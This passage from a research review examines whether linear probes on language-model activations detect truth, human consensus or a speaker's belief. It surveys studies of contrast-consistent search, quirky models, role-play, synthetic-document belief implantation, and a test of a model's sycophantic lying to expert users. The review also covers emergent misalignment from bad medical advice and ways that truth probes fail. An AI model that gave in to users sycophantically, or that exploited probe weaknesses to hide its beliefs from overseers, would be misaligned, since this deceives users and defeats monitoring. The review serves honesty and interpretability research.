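Consensus has close to the lowest possible loss, because people who believed in 48 chromosomes also rejected the claim that the number was not 48. The speaker's belief would also have a low loss, for any speaker with firm opinions. Truth has a slightly lower loss than consensus in the table, but a probe on a 1946 model could recover at most the best estimate, which has a much higher loss than consensus because it is less certain.

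A linear probe can avoid most of this penalty by making w longer, which pushes all its answers towards 0 or 1. If b = 0, for example, multiplying w by five changes a probability of 0.70 to about 0.99. The best estimate then has nearly the same loss as consensus, but the probe's answers no longer reflect the model's uncertainty. Consensus therefore has a loss at least as low as that of the best estimate.

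### What the proofs establish

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss does not single out knowledge at all. Let h(q) be any property of a question q that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. A probe that outputs h(q) for x⁺ and 1 − h(q) for x⁻ has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This probe answers "yes" whenever the number of letters is even, yet no probe can do better. A probe that tracked whether most people would answer "yes" would do equally well, as long as they have a settled opinion.

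Their other theorem starts from an existing probe, with any loss, and an arbitrary list of desired answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, they replace both p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with one minus themselves. The new probe gives every desired answer and has the same consistency term as the old one. The confidence term can change because the original loss has an accidental bias towards low probabilities. The loss is 1.45 when both probabilities are 0.9 but 0.65 when both are 0.1, though the two cases are equally inconsistent. Farquhar and colleagues corrected the loss to treat these cases alike, and the new probe then has exactly the same loss as the old one.

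Both proofs allow the probe to be any function of the text, whereas researchers normally use a linear probe on activations. Farquhar and colleagues say they did not prove that a linear probe could express all these functions, or that training would find them. A linear probe also ends in a sigmoid, which never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so its loss can approach zero but not reach it. A linear probe probably could not tell from a typical activation whether the text has an even number of letters.

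This restriction does much less to rule out consensus, because representing what people believe helps a model predict text. The theorems undermine the argument that a low loss indicates knowledge, but they don't establish which feature a linear probe would find in practice. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann reach a similar conclusion on more philosophical grounds. They argue that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth, and they report that both supervised and unsupervised probes failed in tests on LLaMA 30b.

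### Probes that followed an opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what linear probes find, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Besides contrast-consistent search, they used two standard methods that ignore logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters. The team trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starting points.

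In the simplest test, the model read film reviews, and the probes were meant to detect whether each review was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and many of the contrast-consistent probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

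A linear probe that only detected "Banana" would give the same output for both texts in a pair, so its consistency term would be 1. To get a low loss, the probe has to combine the added word with the label at the end, for example by giving a high output to "Banana" with "positive" and to "Shed" with "negative". One of the researchers explained in an online discussion that the model seems to have a separate direction for this combination, which subtracting the averages does not remove. A commenter who had plotted many sets of true and false statements had never noticed such directions, and doubted that models have them in general. But the method relies on a similar combination even when it works as intended, because whether a label is correct depends on both the label and the review.

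In another experiment, opinions had the same effect as random words. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, then gave her verdict, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately but failed to classify the reviews. For T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

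In the experiment closest to the problem of consensus, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion on the test question. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. The prompt began with examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and it explained that she got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. When the test text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The same probes did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means still gave mostly correct answers about companies.

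Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, a probe could succeed by checking whether the verdict and the final label were the same word. This does not explain the company results, because the test question contains no verdict, but a probe could still have combined the topic with the right answer without representing Alice. The researchers also tested whether probes would pick up real-world beliefs, using claims that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were mostly inconsistent and inaccurate. The experiments therefore show that a search without labels can find the wrong feature, but not that it found a widespread human belief.

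Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether prompt wording affected probes on TruthfulQA, the collection of questions about popular misconceptions. With a default prompt, the probes on Chinchilla were inaccurate. Accuracy rose when the prompt told an imaginary professor to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and also when it gave the same instructions without the professor. They argue that such instructions should not matter to a probe that detects truth. The probe may have been tracking the speaker's belief, and the instructions may have changed what kind of speaker the text seemed to have.

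The consistency term seems to contribute little. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search and PCA agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would predict. They cite Scott Emmons's calculation that PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as contrast-consistent search in Burns's original experiments. Most of the method's accuracy apparently came from the contrast pairs. PCA finds whatever varies most between the two texts of a pair. In the simplified activation above, where truth and consensus always agree, that is again the direction a·u + b·v, so removing the labels leads to the same mixture of truth and consensus.

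*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with more methods and more realistic material. It used Llama 3.1 base models, so its results are more relevant to what models learn in pretraining. One method trained a probe with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it would also work on harder tasks. This is the same strategy as dropping the 20 mislabelled statements, because people hardly ever get such comparisons wrong.

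One of their datasets contained political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and for political stance. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about political stance, all the methods gave answers closer to the stance labels. When it was about factual correctness, the answers were still closer to the stance labels for every method except ensembles of PCA probes, which are weighted combinations of many probes. Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning stood out more in the activations than factual correctness did.

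A model with 8 billion parameters may know little about whether a particular politician quoted a statistic correctly, so the probes may have followed political leaning partly because there was little knowledge of the truth to detect. That explanation is less plausible for the tests on school maths problems, where the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution and did better without any distraction. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

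A probe that tracks political leaning is easier to detect than one that tracks consensus would be. Political leaning was uncorrelated with factual correctness in this dataset, so a probe that followed it scored badly on the factual labels. Consensus agrees with the truth on most questions, so a probe that followed it would score well and appear to track truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed without reliable labels for the task of interest.

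Low confidence would not be a reliable warning either. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths problems with political value judgements, which have no objective answer, and measured how much of the variation in the probes' scores came from the maths. A share of 50% would mean the scores were about equally decisive on both kinds of statement. The share stayed below 60% for every method that lacked the correct labels for the mixed task, even though some of these methods separated right from wrong maths solutions well.

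One possible fix is to remove the distracting feature before searching. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting averages removes only the most prominent difference within a contrast pair, and that the next most prominent may not be knowledge. It proposes sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and subtracting the averages within each cluster. In the film experiment, for example, one cluster could contain the prompts with "Banana" and the other those with "Shed". The added word would then be the same throughout each cluster, so it would no longer distinguish one pair from another. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on some of their tests and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

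The same repair would probably fail on consensus, but for a different reason. To remove consensus, the clusters would have to separate questions people answer "yes" from questions they answer "no". Suppose people are right about 98% of the questions in each cluster. In the "yes" cluster, the text ending in "Yes" is then true 98% of the time, so subtracting the average for that text removes most of the truth signal along with consensus. Canavan and colleagues saw a related effect in contrast-consistent search and PCA, which did significantly worse when trained only on correct maths solutions. Training only on incorrect solutions should also have hurt both methods, but to the researchers' surprise they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. So subtracting averages may remove less of the truth signal than this reasoning suggests.

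### Would a simple encoding favour truth?

Christiano gave a more hopeful argument in his reply to Burns. If a model encodes truth along a single direction, reading that direction is much simpler than almost any way a reporter could cheat in the vault problem. A human simulator has to carry out a long calculation there, while a linear probe only multiplies and adds. Christiano thought that stricter consistency checks could easily rule out any method simpler than calculating answers that look true.

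On this view, how simply a model encodes truth matters more than whether the search for it uses labels. Both approaches would work if the encoding is simple enough, and both could fail if it is not. Burns partly disagreed, because he hoped to combine enough properties of truth to identify it uniquely even if its encoding was complicated. He planned to list all the truth-like features in a model and pick out the right one.

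Christiano's argument is much weaker if pretraining has already produced a representation of what people believe. A probe may then be able to read that representation with a single direction, which has exactly as many parameters as a direction for truth. Burns accepted something close to this in the same exchange, saying he suspected that current models encode what a human would call true in a roughly linear way. He thought Christiano agreed.

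A common way to make simplicity precise is to penalise the length of w during training, but this favours whichever signal the model encodes more strongly, whether or not that signal is truth. In the simplified activation, a probe that reads only truth needs a length of 1/a to give a reading of 1 on a true statement, and a probe that reads only consensus needs a length of 1/b. If b is twice a, the truth probe is twice as long, and a penalty on the squared length is four times as large. The shortest probe uses both signals and points along a·u + b·v, like the probes that subtract averages or use PCA.

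Truth could still be simpler to read than the beliefs of a minority if the network stores one shared picture of the world and stores departures from it separately. A probe would then need only one direction to read the shared picture, but would have to combine several to read the beliefs of flat-Earthers. The probe would still not distinguish truth from errors that nearly every writer shares, because those errors would be part of the shared picture.

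Truth could also have an advantage on questions that people have never considered. The network would have no stored opinion to retrieve, and simulating a person's reasoning might take more computation than the network performs while reading one sentence. But this advantage would exist only if the network had worked out the answer and connected it to the sentence. Christiano found it harder to picture why a model would encode claims in a simple way if no human understands them, though he still thought a simple encoding more likely than not.

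Burns wanted methods without labels because nothing in them refers to what people know. He saw success on questions that people can answer as evidence that such a method might also work on questions that they cannot. Christiano liked the approach but pointed out that human ability is a special level for language models in particular, because they are pretrained on text written at that level. The people who wrote the text could answer most of the questions that researchers use as tests, and on those questions a feature for what people would say gives the same answers as a feature for truth. The two features give different answers mainly on questions that people get wrong or cannot answer, and success on easier questions is weak evidence of which feature the probe will follow there.

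Christiano was most concerned about Burns's other worry, that a model might never connect its knowledge to language, especially once no pretraining text ties its beliefs to what people say. So he was particularly interested in whether these methods work on networks that play Go, which do not learn from a large body of mostly true sentences. A Go network is also not trained on text that would reward it for representing what people say about a position, so a probe that identified winning positions would be less likely to be detecting human opinion. But success on Go would not settle whether the methods find truth in language models, because they would not have been tested on a network where what people believe is as easy to find as what is true.

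## What probes read when a belief and the truth come apart

Researchers have built disagreement sets in which the mistaken belief comes from one character, a past era, part of today's public, or documents the researchers produced themselves. The more people share a mistake, the more directly the test addresses the worry that models represent human consensus rather than truth, but the harder the test is to build.

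### One speaker who is wrong

Mallen and colleagues trained models to imitate a speaker who makes mistakes. They took eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice, but when it names Bob, they make errors that follow simple rules. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

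The researchers trained probes on prompts that named Alice and tested them on prompts that named Bob. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one. The two can differ in Bob's prompts, so the test shows which one the probe learned to read.

They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. They then placed each probe between two reference points:

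gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, which scores badly against the correct labels because Bob is often wrong. A probe that followed the model's output would recover about 0% of the gap, and one that predicted the correct answers as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's would recover about 100%.

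The best method, a linear probe trained on labelled contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder setting, probes trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. So the activations still contained the correct answer when the model was about to give a wrong one, and a probe could find it without training on any prompts that named Bob.

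Probes on middle layers usually kept reading the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe nearly matched its best performance on the kind of prompt it was trained on. This pattern resembles Dearnaley's guess that a model computes a common answer about halfway through its layers and then adjusts it for the writer, although here fine-tuning produced the adjustment.

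Contrast-consistent search did worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, and 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's. The extra questions hurt its performance, even though a method that needs no labels should benefit from more unlabelled data.

The main result is more striking because several of the question sets ask what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?" Bob decides by longitude, so he says yes to any city east of Greenwich. The correct answer to such a question is Bob's opinion, but on this set the best probe recovered 92% of the gap towards the city's actual location.

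However, Alice is always right, so none of these tests separates the truth from Alice's belief. Training also favored keeping the correct answer available for Bob's questions, because the network needed the same calculation for Alice's. If every writer in the training text shared a mistake, no one would supply the correct answer as Alice does. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual patterns of probe readings across layers. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, but it would probably not flag a universal misconception, because the model would process that in the usual way.

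Characters in ordinary text are often wrong about things the reader knows. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories of this kind. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They then trained separate probes for whether the statement was true in the story and whether Noor would believe it.

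They trained these probes on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true in the story. Most did no better than chance at detecting what the character believed, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads encoded both, so a probe could detect whether the character's belief matched the facts.

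These signals also affect the model's answers. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations along a direction for "the character believes this, but it is false", the model's accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%. A random direction left it at 33%. Accuracy on characters with true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the effect was to make the model more likely to assume a character was mistaken.

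Later work suggests that models' representations of facts are more robust than their representations of beliefs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which the representation of a story's facts stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed, while the representation of other people's beliefs shifted even with changes that should not matter. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many attention heads in a video model accurately captured a character's belief, but the scenes took place in a very simple two-dimensional grid.

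These results confirm that a model can represent the facts of a story separately from what a character believes. But as with the story of the missing cookies, a probe for those facts could equally be a probe for what the author believes.

The mistaken person may also be the model's user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a post-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters a set of science and maths questions. They then repeated the questions with a message from a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as "sycophantic lying" when the model switched from its first answer to the user's, and paired each case with one in which the model kept its answer.

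Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely separated the two kinds of answer, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Similar probes did better on the base version of the model (0.74) than on the post-trained version (0.62). A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well, so the activations contained the information, but training on ordinary statements alone was not enough to extract it reliably.

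The model may not have been lying in these cases. A mathematician's opinion is evidence about a maths problem, so a model that changes its answer might also have changed its estimate of what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* cites a similar 2025 argument that prompts can alter what a model believes, which makes it unclear whether a contradictory answer is a lie. The probes' low scores could therefore mean that the model's best estimate had moved towards the user's answer.

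A second test by Ying and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and labeled true statements as lies because the user expected falsehoods. With these labels, a probe that read literal truth would score close to 0, and a probe that read what the prompt called for would score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements again scored about 0.55, so they followed neither consistently.

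### A past era

A belief that a whole era held is closer to human consensus than one invented for Bob. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, tests whether a model's truth reading changes when the model plays someone from the past. The researchers used ten historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five character types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each of these 15 characters, they had another model write 120 statements in each of several categories, two of which form the main comparison.

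- Era-believed statements are false, but the character would probably have accepted them. One of Darwin's is that the ether transmits light waves.
- Era-false statements are also false and cover similar topics, but the character would have rejected them.

Since both kinds are false today, a probe that reads only present-day truth should score them about equally. A probe that also responds to what the character believed should score the first kind higher.

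The researchers trained linear probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. They then induced each character in four ways, in order of increasing depth: describing the character in the prompt, giving the model up to 32 biographical facts in the character's voice, fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character, and putting it through a longer procedure called Open Character Training. They used Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct as the main model and a smaller Qwen model as a check.

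A judging model rated 98.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers to questions about its name, birthplace and so on as embodying the character. But fine-tuning hardly changed its truth readings. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, falsehoods believed in the era rose by 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

Before any role-play, era-believed and era-false statements had almost the same scores, so both kinds probably read as less clearly false than the simple falsehoods that set the zero point. A reading of 0.43 therefore does not mean that the model half accepts the ether. The near-tie is perhaps the study's most informative result for this report's question. If the probe scored statements higher because informed people had once believed them and written them down, era-believed statements would have scored higher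 than era-false ones even with no character in the prompt. In one comparison of raw scores, they scored slightly lower, at −1.10 against −0.97 for era-false statements, while era-true statements scored +0.41.

The researchers also trained a second probe to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements. It was right 95.2% of the time, so the activations contain information that correlates with past belief. This probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.023.

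The cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because two probes can have nearly perpendicular directions and still agree in practice. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on another. A version that weights directions by how much the activations vary along them explained 98%. The second probe may also have picked up differences in style, since the writing model was asked for genuine misconceptions of the era in one instruction and partly for fabricated claims in another. Neither point affects the near-equal scores on the truth probe.

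Role-play had a small selective effect. It changed the scores of all kinds of statements, but the changes favoured era-believed falsehoods over era-false ones. The difference between the two changes, in raw probe scores, was 0.86 for the descriptive prompt and 0.93 for fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 characters. Part of this effect may not depend on the particular character. At a different layer, biographical facts about the right character produced a difference of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts about other characters and 0.33 for neutral encyclopaedia facts.

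The model's behaviour fits the probe readings. The researchers made the fine-tuned model assert an era-believed claim and then told it that many experts disagreed. It defended the claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It was more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. After Open Character Training, the model defended 62% of its era-believed claims, and the probe readings moved further too, by 0.12. That procedure also lowered the readings of some modern truths that the era had rejected, which the shallower methods did not. Enough training on a character's worldview can therefore shift the probe readings, so the probe does not always track present-day truth.

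The paper lists several caveats besides the possible confound with likelihood. Its probes may track coherence rather than belief, and they may respond to a different property when the falsehoods are plausible ones from the past. The researchers also trained the probes on plain text but used them on chat-formatted text. On chat text, the probes at layer 56 of the Llama model still ranked true above false, with an AUROC of 0.92, but those at layers 24 to 30 did no better than chance. Several of the supporting results, including the comparison with facts about other characters, come from layer 30.

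Both models were post-trained, so by default they answer as an assistant that usually reports modern facts. A base model has no such default, so its truth reading might follow a character's beliefs more closely, unless models already learn to separate facts from characters' beliefs in pretraining. This study's results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, obtained a result that seems to point the other way. They worked with Gemma 3, a post-trained model with 27 billion parameters, and wrote yes-or-no questions of two kinds. Generic questions concerned basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The others concerned the subject of a particular conversation. They fitted a probe to the generic questions and measured

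margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and the sum covers all the questions. A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

A short prompt announcing "opposite day", with a few reversed answers, turned the margin negative even for basic science questions. The researchers suspected that this probe was tracking which answer fit the situation, so they trained a new one that also had to be right on opposite-day prompts. They then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and another in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly stable for generic questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's subject. The effect appeared even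 though a different model had produced the conversations. A science-fiction story, presented as such in the prompt, had a much weaker effect.

The two studies are compatible if a probe's reading depends on whether the context contains claims about the question itself. The prompt "you are Charles Darwin" mostly supplies an identity, while the chakra conversation contains repeated assertions of the claims that the researchers then asked about. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change because the conversation cues a role. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the probe tracks what is presented as established in the preceding text. Under either explanation, the same direction can represent different things at different points in a text, and a probe's reading at the end of a long conversation may reflect the speaker's belief even if its reading of an isolated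 sentence does not.

### Mistakes that many people make today

Popular misconceptions seem to be the most natural set of cases where belief and truth disagree, because many living people hold and write about them. The best-known collection is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022. A year later, Li and colleagues used it to develop inference-time intervention. They trained linear probes on individual attention heads to separate true answers from false ones, chose the heads where the probes worked best, and pushed the activations along those directions while the model generated its answer. The models became more truthful, which indicates that the directions influence the output and don't just correlate with it.

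This shows that a model can represent something more accurate than the popular answer, but not that it represents something more accurate than what well-informed people believe. Encyclopaedias, teachers and journalists often correct popular misconceptions, and TruthfulQA's answer key draws on such sources. A probe that followed informed opinion would score well on the whole test.

Early results on base models also suggest caution about how often a model represents the correct answer internally but outputs a popular mistake. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared the answers of two base models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with the readings of linear probes on the same models. When asked whether Sting is a police officer, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gave "no" a probability of 0.9. On a collection of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, the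 probes were right 71.0% of the time for GPT-J, compared with 50.4% for asking the model directly. On the other two collections, the probes' advantage was under five percentage points.

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the output were. If a model stored the truth but wrote the misconception, the probe should often be confidently right when the output was confidently wrong. Such cases were common only among the crowdworkers' claims, where the probes also made many errors. Most disagreements arose because the probe or the model had low confidence. The probes were also trained on many labelled examples, whereas the models answered without any, and the researchers tried only one wording for each test. The models were weak by present standards, so a stronger model might well show more hidden knowledge.

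More recent evidence comes from claims that nearly everyone accepts but that are not literally true. Ying and colleagues tested probes on five kinds of statement, including facts about fictional worlds, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Frodo never existed, but anyone who knows the story will call the statement true. Probes trained on empirical facts, such as the boiling point of water, also separated correct from incorrect statements about fiction. They transferred to ethical statements too, where the label "true" meant that people generally regard a behaviour as right.

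The probes seem to have detected something like agreement with the accepted account of whatever a sentence is about. If they had detected literal facts about the physical world, they should have marked both versions of a claim about Frodo as false. They could have been detecting human consensus, or truth in a broader sense, because a reader naturally takes a sentence about Frodo to mean "in the story". The result is therefore evidence against a feature that tracks only facts about the physical world, but it does not show whether the probes detected truth or belief.

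Facts and fiction were still partly separate, however. Ying and colleagues repeatedly found a direction that worked for all kinds of statement, removed it from the activations, and trained again. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate on every kind. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that worked for one kind and were near chance on the rest. So a network can store what statements about boiling water and statements about hobbits have in common, and also some difference between them, which Dearnaley had seen no reason to expect.

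The directions also differed in their effects on the model's answers. The researchers pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along each direction and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

on about 1,000 factual questions. Most of the specialised directions helped a little, by 0.05 on average. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07. A probe that works on every kind of statement may thus be reading a mixture of signals that the model does not itself use as a single measure of truth, which complicates the lesson that inference-time intervention seemed to teach.

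*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes closer to testing popular misconceptions in a separate experiment on emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. The researchers measured how far this training moved false statements towards the true end of the probe's scale. In the Llama model, conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a film studio staged the moon landing, rose by 0.16, while simple factual errors, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", rose by 0.01. In one Qwen model, conspiracy theories rose by 0.18 and factual errors by 0.08. In the other, conspiracy theories rose by 0.02 and factual errors fell by 0.02.

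None of the training examples concerned the moon landing. The bad advice may have shifted the model towards the beliefs of a certain kind of writer, who would doubt the moon landing but still know where Paris is. If so, the truth reading can move towards a belief that real people share. But the reading rose most for statements that denied or praised historical atrocities, and conspiracy theories also differ from simple errors in tone and moral content, so shared belief may not be the cause.

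A cleaner test would copy the design of the role-play study and match each misconception with a falsehood that nobody believes. For example, "people use only 10% of their brains" could be paired with "people use only 40% of their brains". Both are false, so a probe that tracks truth should give both low scores, while a probe that tracks popular belief should score the first higher. A probe that tracks expert consensus would also give both low scores, so even a perfect set of popular misconceptions would distinguish truth only from what the public believes, not from what experts believe.

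### False claims in the training text

In all these experiments, the researchers worked with whatever the model had already learned about the facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead chose false claims and trained a model on documents they had produced that treated those claims as true. They then checked whether the model's truth readings changed to match.

The researchers described a world in which each claim was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. They then used a language model to write papers, news articles, textbooks and other documents set in that world. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using next-token prediction as in pretraining. This resembles a small false consensus, since many apparently separate sources agree and none contradicts the claim.

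The claims fell into four groups according to how plausible the model should have found them beforehand.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the earlier training text contained |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports that contradict it |
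| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it throughout |

Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They gave each probe two statements, one with the false claim and one with the fact it replaced. They counted the implanted claim as a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. After the model was trained on the documents, the rate of these reversals was high for most claims, but not for the egregious ones.

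Probe readings also often reversed when the researchers left the model's parameters unchanged and asserted the claim in a persuasive system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. They used the most effective of 20 such prompts. The prompted model often gave up the claim in a debate or when told to answer from first principles, while the model trained on documents usually kept it under the same pressure. A standard probe gave similar readings in both cases, so it did not distinguish a claim the model had absorbed from one the prompt had only asserted. This agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that the text immediately before a question can reverse the reading.

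In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, labeling the implanted claims correctly, and tested it on the one left out. If a single direction still separated the truth from the documents' false claims, this probe should have found it.

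The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. For the claims it missed, the researchers found no linear signal that marked the claim as false and also worked on other subjects.

Nothing in the model's training text showed what Indonesia actually did in January 2025, so the false claim was the model's best estimate and no probe could have done better. The misses on the earlier claims are more troubling. Pretraining had presumably included reports of Johnson's real decision, but the newer documents outweighed them so thoroughly that no usable trace of the truth remained where the probe was applied.

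A direction that detects the other falsehoods may not represent disbelief, either. The invented documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages did. The researchers found that one of these stricter probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. They had included true implanted claims so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting artificial documents, but false claims may still have produced stranger documents than true ones.

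The most encouraging result in the study is that the model resisted the egregious claims. Much of physics depends on gravity's inverse square law, including the orbits of planets and the length of the year, and training on 40,000 documents did not fully dislodge it. The model would use the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but then identify it as false when the researchers asked what was wrong with a passage that stated it. A feature that tracked the model's best estimate of the truth should resist a claim that conflicts with so much else. But a feature that tracked the amount of human agreement should resist it too, because the training text contains far more people asserting the inverse square law than asserting that Dustin Johnson changed tours.

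Plausibility, popularity and connection to other facts all increase together in the study's implanted claims, so it can't separate these explanations. It could have done so by implanting one claim that many people had asserted but that little else depended on, and another that few had asserted but that followed from a lot of other knowledge. The model had also been through post-training, and its training on the false documents came last and was concentrated, whereas pretraining mixes false claims with everything else.

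### What counted as true

Each of these studies needed a label for the truth, and the researchers had to get it from somewhere.

| Study | Whose claim departs from the label | What counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Bob | Correct answers in each dataset |
| Zhu and colleagues | A character in a story | What the narrator reports |
| Ying and colleagues, test of sycophancy | The user | The model's own first answer |
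| *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* | A past era | Present-day scientific and historical consensus |
| Slocum and colleagues | Invented documents | The accepted fact that the documents contradict |

Except in the stories and the sycophancy test, the labels match what well-informed people now believe. This includes the sums in the quirky models' questions, since anyone competent who worked them out would agree with the label. A probe that followed current expert consensus would therefore score the same on each of these questions as a probe that followed the truth. The studies give good evidence that a truth reading can differ from one speaker's belief, and some evidence that it can differ from the belief of an era, but they cannot show that it ever differs from what today's experts believe.

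The chromosome count shows how easily such a test could mislead. Suppose researchers in 1946 had been able to run the role-play study, with de Winiwarter in 1912 as one of the characters. They would have labelled "a man's cells contain 47 chromosomes" as a falsehood he believed and "a man's cells contain 48 chromosomes" as true. If a probe scored 48 above 47, they would have reported that it could distinguish the truth from an outdated belief. They would have labelled 46, the actual number, as a falsehood he rejected, so a probe that correctly identified it as true would have scored lower on their test.

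## Testing probes on questions no source could answer

To separate truth from expert opinion, researchers need questions with checkable answers that the people who wrote the training text did not know or got wrong. Burns proposed such a test in 2022, for a future model that would represent facts no human knows.

### Burns's proposal and the confident human

Burns expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. When a network reads a question and an answer, it may help to represent whether the answer is true and whether people would think so. It would rarely help to represent what Bill Gates would think, unless the prompt asked about him. Burns therefore proposed listing all the truth-like features. A method like contrast-consistent search would find one, then another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

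If the model's own view is among the listed features, the researcher only has to identify it, which takes k yes-or-no decisions for a list of 2ᵏ features. Burns guessed that one to three decisions would be enough, and he didn't think even ten, which would cover 1,024 features, was many.

In the simplest case the list has two entries, one for what a human would say and one for what the model takes to be true. Burns pointed out that humans would know less than such a model. On a question that only the model can answer, the feature for human belief should be near 50/50, meaning "I don't know", while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident yes or no. The researcher would not need to know the answer, because the test compares only how confident the two features are.

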